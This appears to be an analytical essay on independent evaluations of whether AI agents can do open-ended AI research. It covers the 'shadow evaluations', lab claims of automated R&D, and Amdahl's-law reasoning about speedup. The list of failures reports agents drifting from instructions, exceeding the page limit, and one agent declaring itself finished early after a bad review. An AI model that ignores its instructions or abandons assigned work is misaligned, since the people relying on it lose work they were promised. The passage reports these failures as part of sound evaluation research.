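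Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. One success is enough to justify such a warning, but it is little evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the test didn't show whether the agent could have answered any. The team acknowledges that a single run is also a poor way to compare two models, because the same agent may do much better or worse on its next attempt.

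### Giving an agent somebody else's research question

CRUX then turned to AI research. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), evaluators had mostly tested agents' ability to do this research in two ways. The first is to have an agent improve a number that a program can check, such as the time it takes to train a small model. Agents have beaten human experts at several such tasks. But a researcher often has to decide which number matters, or notice that an approach has failed.

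The second is to send papers written by AI to a conference and see whether the anonymous reviewers accept them. A system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers that were submitted to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But peer review is a noisy test. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

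Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing for a conference. The agent can't have seen the findings in its training data or find them online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. TabPFN becomes less accurate when new data differ too much from the examples it was given, and nobody may notice for months. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy had fallen, but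 not when the data had changed harmlessly. The design also had to exploit something specific to models like TabPFN.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, at a very high level of reasoning effort. For each question, it had $3,000 to spend on model use, a separate computing budget, web access and five days. It could delegate work to other copies of itself and request reviews of its drafts from a copy that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The team fixed a software fault, added a sixth day and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no advice on the research.

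The authors of the original papers rejected both results.

| Criterion (highest score) | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (6) | 2 | 1 |
| Grader's confidence (5) | 4 | 5 |

On the first question, the agent picked five traits by hand, such as cheerful and formal. It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who wrote the review, pointed out that this was potentially circular. But he found it interesting that a model could pick up the style of a misbehaving model without misbehaving itself.

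On the second, the agent tried several signals from inside TabPFN, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the other reviewer, agreed from his own experience that the signals it tried don't work, but called the conclusion "a huge leap". The agent offered a simpler alarm instead. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data.

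### Good engineers with poor judgment

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and wrote code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures.

1. The agents misjudged what a good paper requires. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as real findings.
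2. They didn't respond creatively to criticism. Their AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that Africa and Nguyen later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and made narrower claims.
3. They didn't start again when an approach failed. In the TabPFN run, the agent had rejected six ideas within 14 hours and didn't look for a seventh, although it had more than 100 hours left.
4. They managed time and money badly. Both runs used less than half of the $3,000, and one agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another bad review.
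5. They gradually stopped following instructions. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them unread.

The test may have partly caused the third failure, because the agents had to submit a paper and had no option to say that they had found nothing worth publishing. The coauthors disagree about the second failure. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents got locked into an early belief.

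Unlike the organisers of many open-world evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues asked for predictions beforehand. Twelve collaborators answered a survey before seeing any results, though not all answered every question.

| Possible outcome | What the collaborators expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Authors rate the paper at least a weak accept | 30% chance (median) | Neither paper came close |
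| A novel answer, or one that impresses the reviewer, without an acceptable paper | 60% chance (median) | Some minor findings interested the authors |
| Agent takes shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Agent gets stuck in errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 said yes | Only one software fault needed a person |
| Agent reports its results selectively | 7 of 11 said yes | The team found no sign of it |

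The rejections were therefore not very surprising. The collaborators were more clearly wrong about the agents' engineering and honesty, which were better than they had expected. Sceptics could accurately cite the first row and believers the fourth.

### How much do two rejections prove?

The obvious weakness is the sample of two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a remark he said he wouldn't include in a real review. But a researcher can miss the point of someone else's paper and still do good work. Africa and Nguyen are also coauthors of the evaluation, so they weren't independent of the people running it.

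I doubt that bias explains the scores, because many of the faults would be plain to any reader. -

The paper on personality traits had no charts in its main text, and both papers were hard to follow even after the rewrite. Two other controls would be more useful than a stricter grader. The first is a human baseline, since the original authors spent months on their questions and nobody knows how a good doctoral student would have done in six days. The second is to show the original authors' papers to the agents' own reviewing copies. These copies never recommended acceptance, which might mean that they can recognise bad research or that they reject everything, and their reviews of the original papers would help to tell which.

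The harness also complicates these results, as it did with ARC-AGI-3. A fault in OpenClaw forced the agent to restart 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other, and each restart erased some of what it had been keeping track of. In the survey, only one of the 12 collaborators ruled out that a better harness could rescue a failed run. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent improved on the first by finding a suitable real-world dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced an underpowered study with nothing new in it. This result makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the original failure.

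Some of the organisers' core team have argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and the organisers say this could have affected the design and their reading of the logs. They tried to counter this by holding practice runs, adding instructions to prevent failures they had already seen, extending the deadline and recruiting collaborators with other views. They also published the reviews and survey answers, along with the agent's full logs for the one paper that is now public. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would like "adversarial collaborators" in the core team next time.

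An adversarial collaborator would probably have asked what a failure would show. Suppose someone who expects fast automation had given the agents a 30% chance of an acceptance, and a sceptic had given them 10%. An acceptance would then favour the first view by 3 to 1, but a rejection would favour the sceptic by only 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. The AI 2027 authors, whose median dates for strong AGI are 2030 and later, could easily have expected agents to fail this test in mid-2026.

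### Evidence that only the laboratories hold

People who think AI research is already being automated mostly cite AI companies' own figures. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities.

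| Claim | What it measures | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues: agents failed at open-ended research | Whether an agent can write a publishable paper on an open question | Anyone can read the reviews, and the full logs for one paper |
| Anthropic: Claude led 26% of the work | Who led each piece of work, as rated by Anthropic's own models | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: it has a research intern | Whether a system can do defined tasks under human direction | OpenAI |

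These claims don't contradict each other. Much of the work in an AI company is engineering, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did well, and under OpenAI's definition people still provide the kind of judgment that the agents lacked. An outsider can't tell how much of Anthropic's 26% required such judgment. It would help to know which tasks Anthropic counted, how it weighted small tasks against large ones, and how often its researchers would agree with the ratings.

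Earlier claims had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic cited Claude's rising success rate on "open-ended" programming sessions as evidence of self-improvement, but a language model had judged which sessions succeeded. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page report on the model's abilities and risks doesn't mention this.

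Outsiders can't always run their own tests on the strongest models either. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to use Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. There may be good safety reasons for this, but it lets a company answer any negative result by saying that its best system would have done better.

### How much does the remaining human work matter?

Even if everyone accepted all of these figures, they would still disagree about what follows. Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, then:

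overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

With AI working 100 times faster than people, this gives:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

The share in the formula is a share of the time the work used to take, so Anthropic's 26% can't be used there directly. The table helps explain why one side can stay calm about the same progress that alarms the other. Automating the first half of research only doubles its speed, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last tenth, which AI 2027 predicts will happen.

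Kapoor and Narayanan think that agents that improve measurable things, such as a model's efficiency, can speed up some kinds of progress but won't produce explosive progress in general. They concede that it isn't yet clear whether explosive progress depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues cite a July 2026 working paper by Tom Cunningham and others at the Elasticity Institute. Cunningham and his colleagues distinguish a speedup in narrow abilities from one in broad abilities, and call for more data on how AI compares with human researchers across the whole job. Outsiders can check the paper's economic reasoning, but its forecasts depend on data that mostly belong to AI companies.

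Some of that data may become easier to check. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, describe growing calls for independent evaluators, including ones embedded in the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has agreed to some form of this. He also reports that it has published figures on how well its successive base models predict text and has suggested using them to track progress. These figures are harder to dispute than ratings of who led a project, but they measure the results of research and don't show whether people or AI did the work. An embedded evaluator could check that directly, for example by picking 100 random tasks from Anthropic's index and asking the researchers involved what they contributed.

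### Repeating the test on newer models

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with more papers and stronger models. Princeton says that CRUX has completed several experiments, but no later results on AI research seem to have appeared by November 2026. Meanwhile, Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008, on its third day of work. This is much more impressive than anything in the shadow evaluations. But somebody had already stated the conjecture, and mathematicians can check a proof, so the result doesn't show that a system can choose a good question or recognise a weak experiment.

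The failed workshop of 2025 might also go differently now. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz writes that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, though he adds that they might not. Anyone who gives this a substantial chance disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about the near term, and the two sides could test that disagreement with perhaps 20 unpublished papers. Each side would forecast how many of the agents' answers will be good enough to accept, both now and a year later. Outside experts would grade the answers without knowing which came from agents and which from human researchers working to the same deadline. If Kapoor and Narayanan had said so beforehand, a rise from none to two acceptable answers would fit their view, while a rise to 15 would be hard for them to explain.
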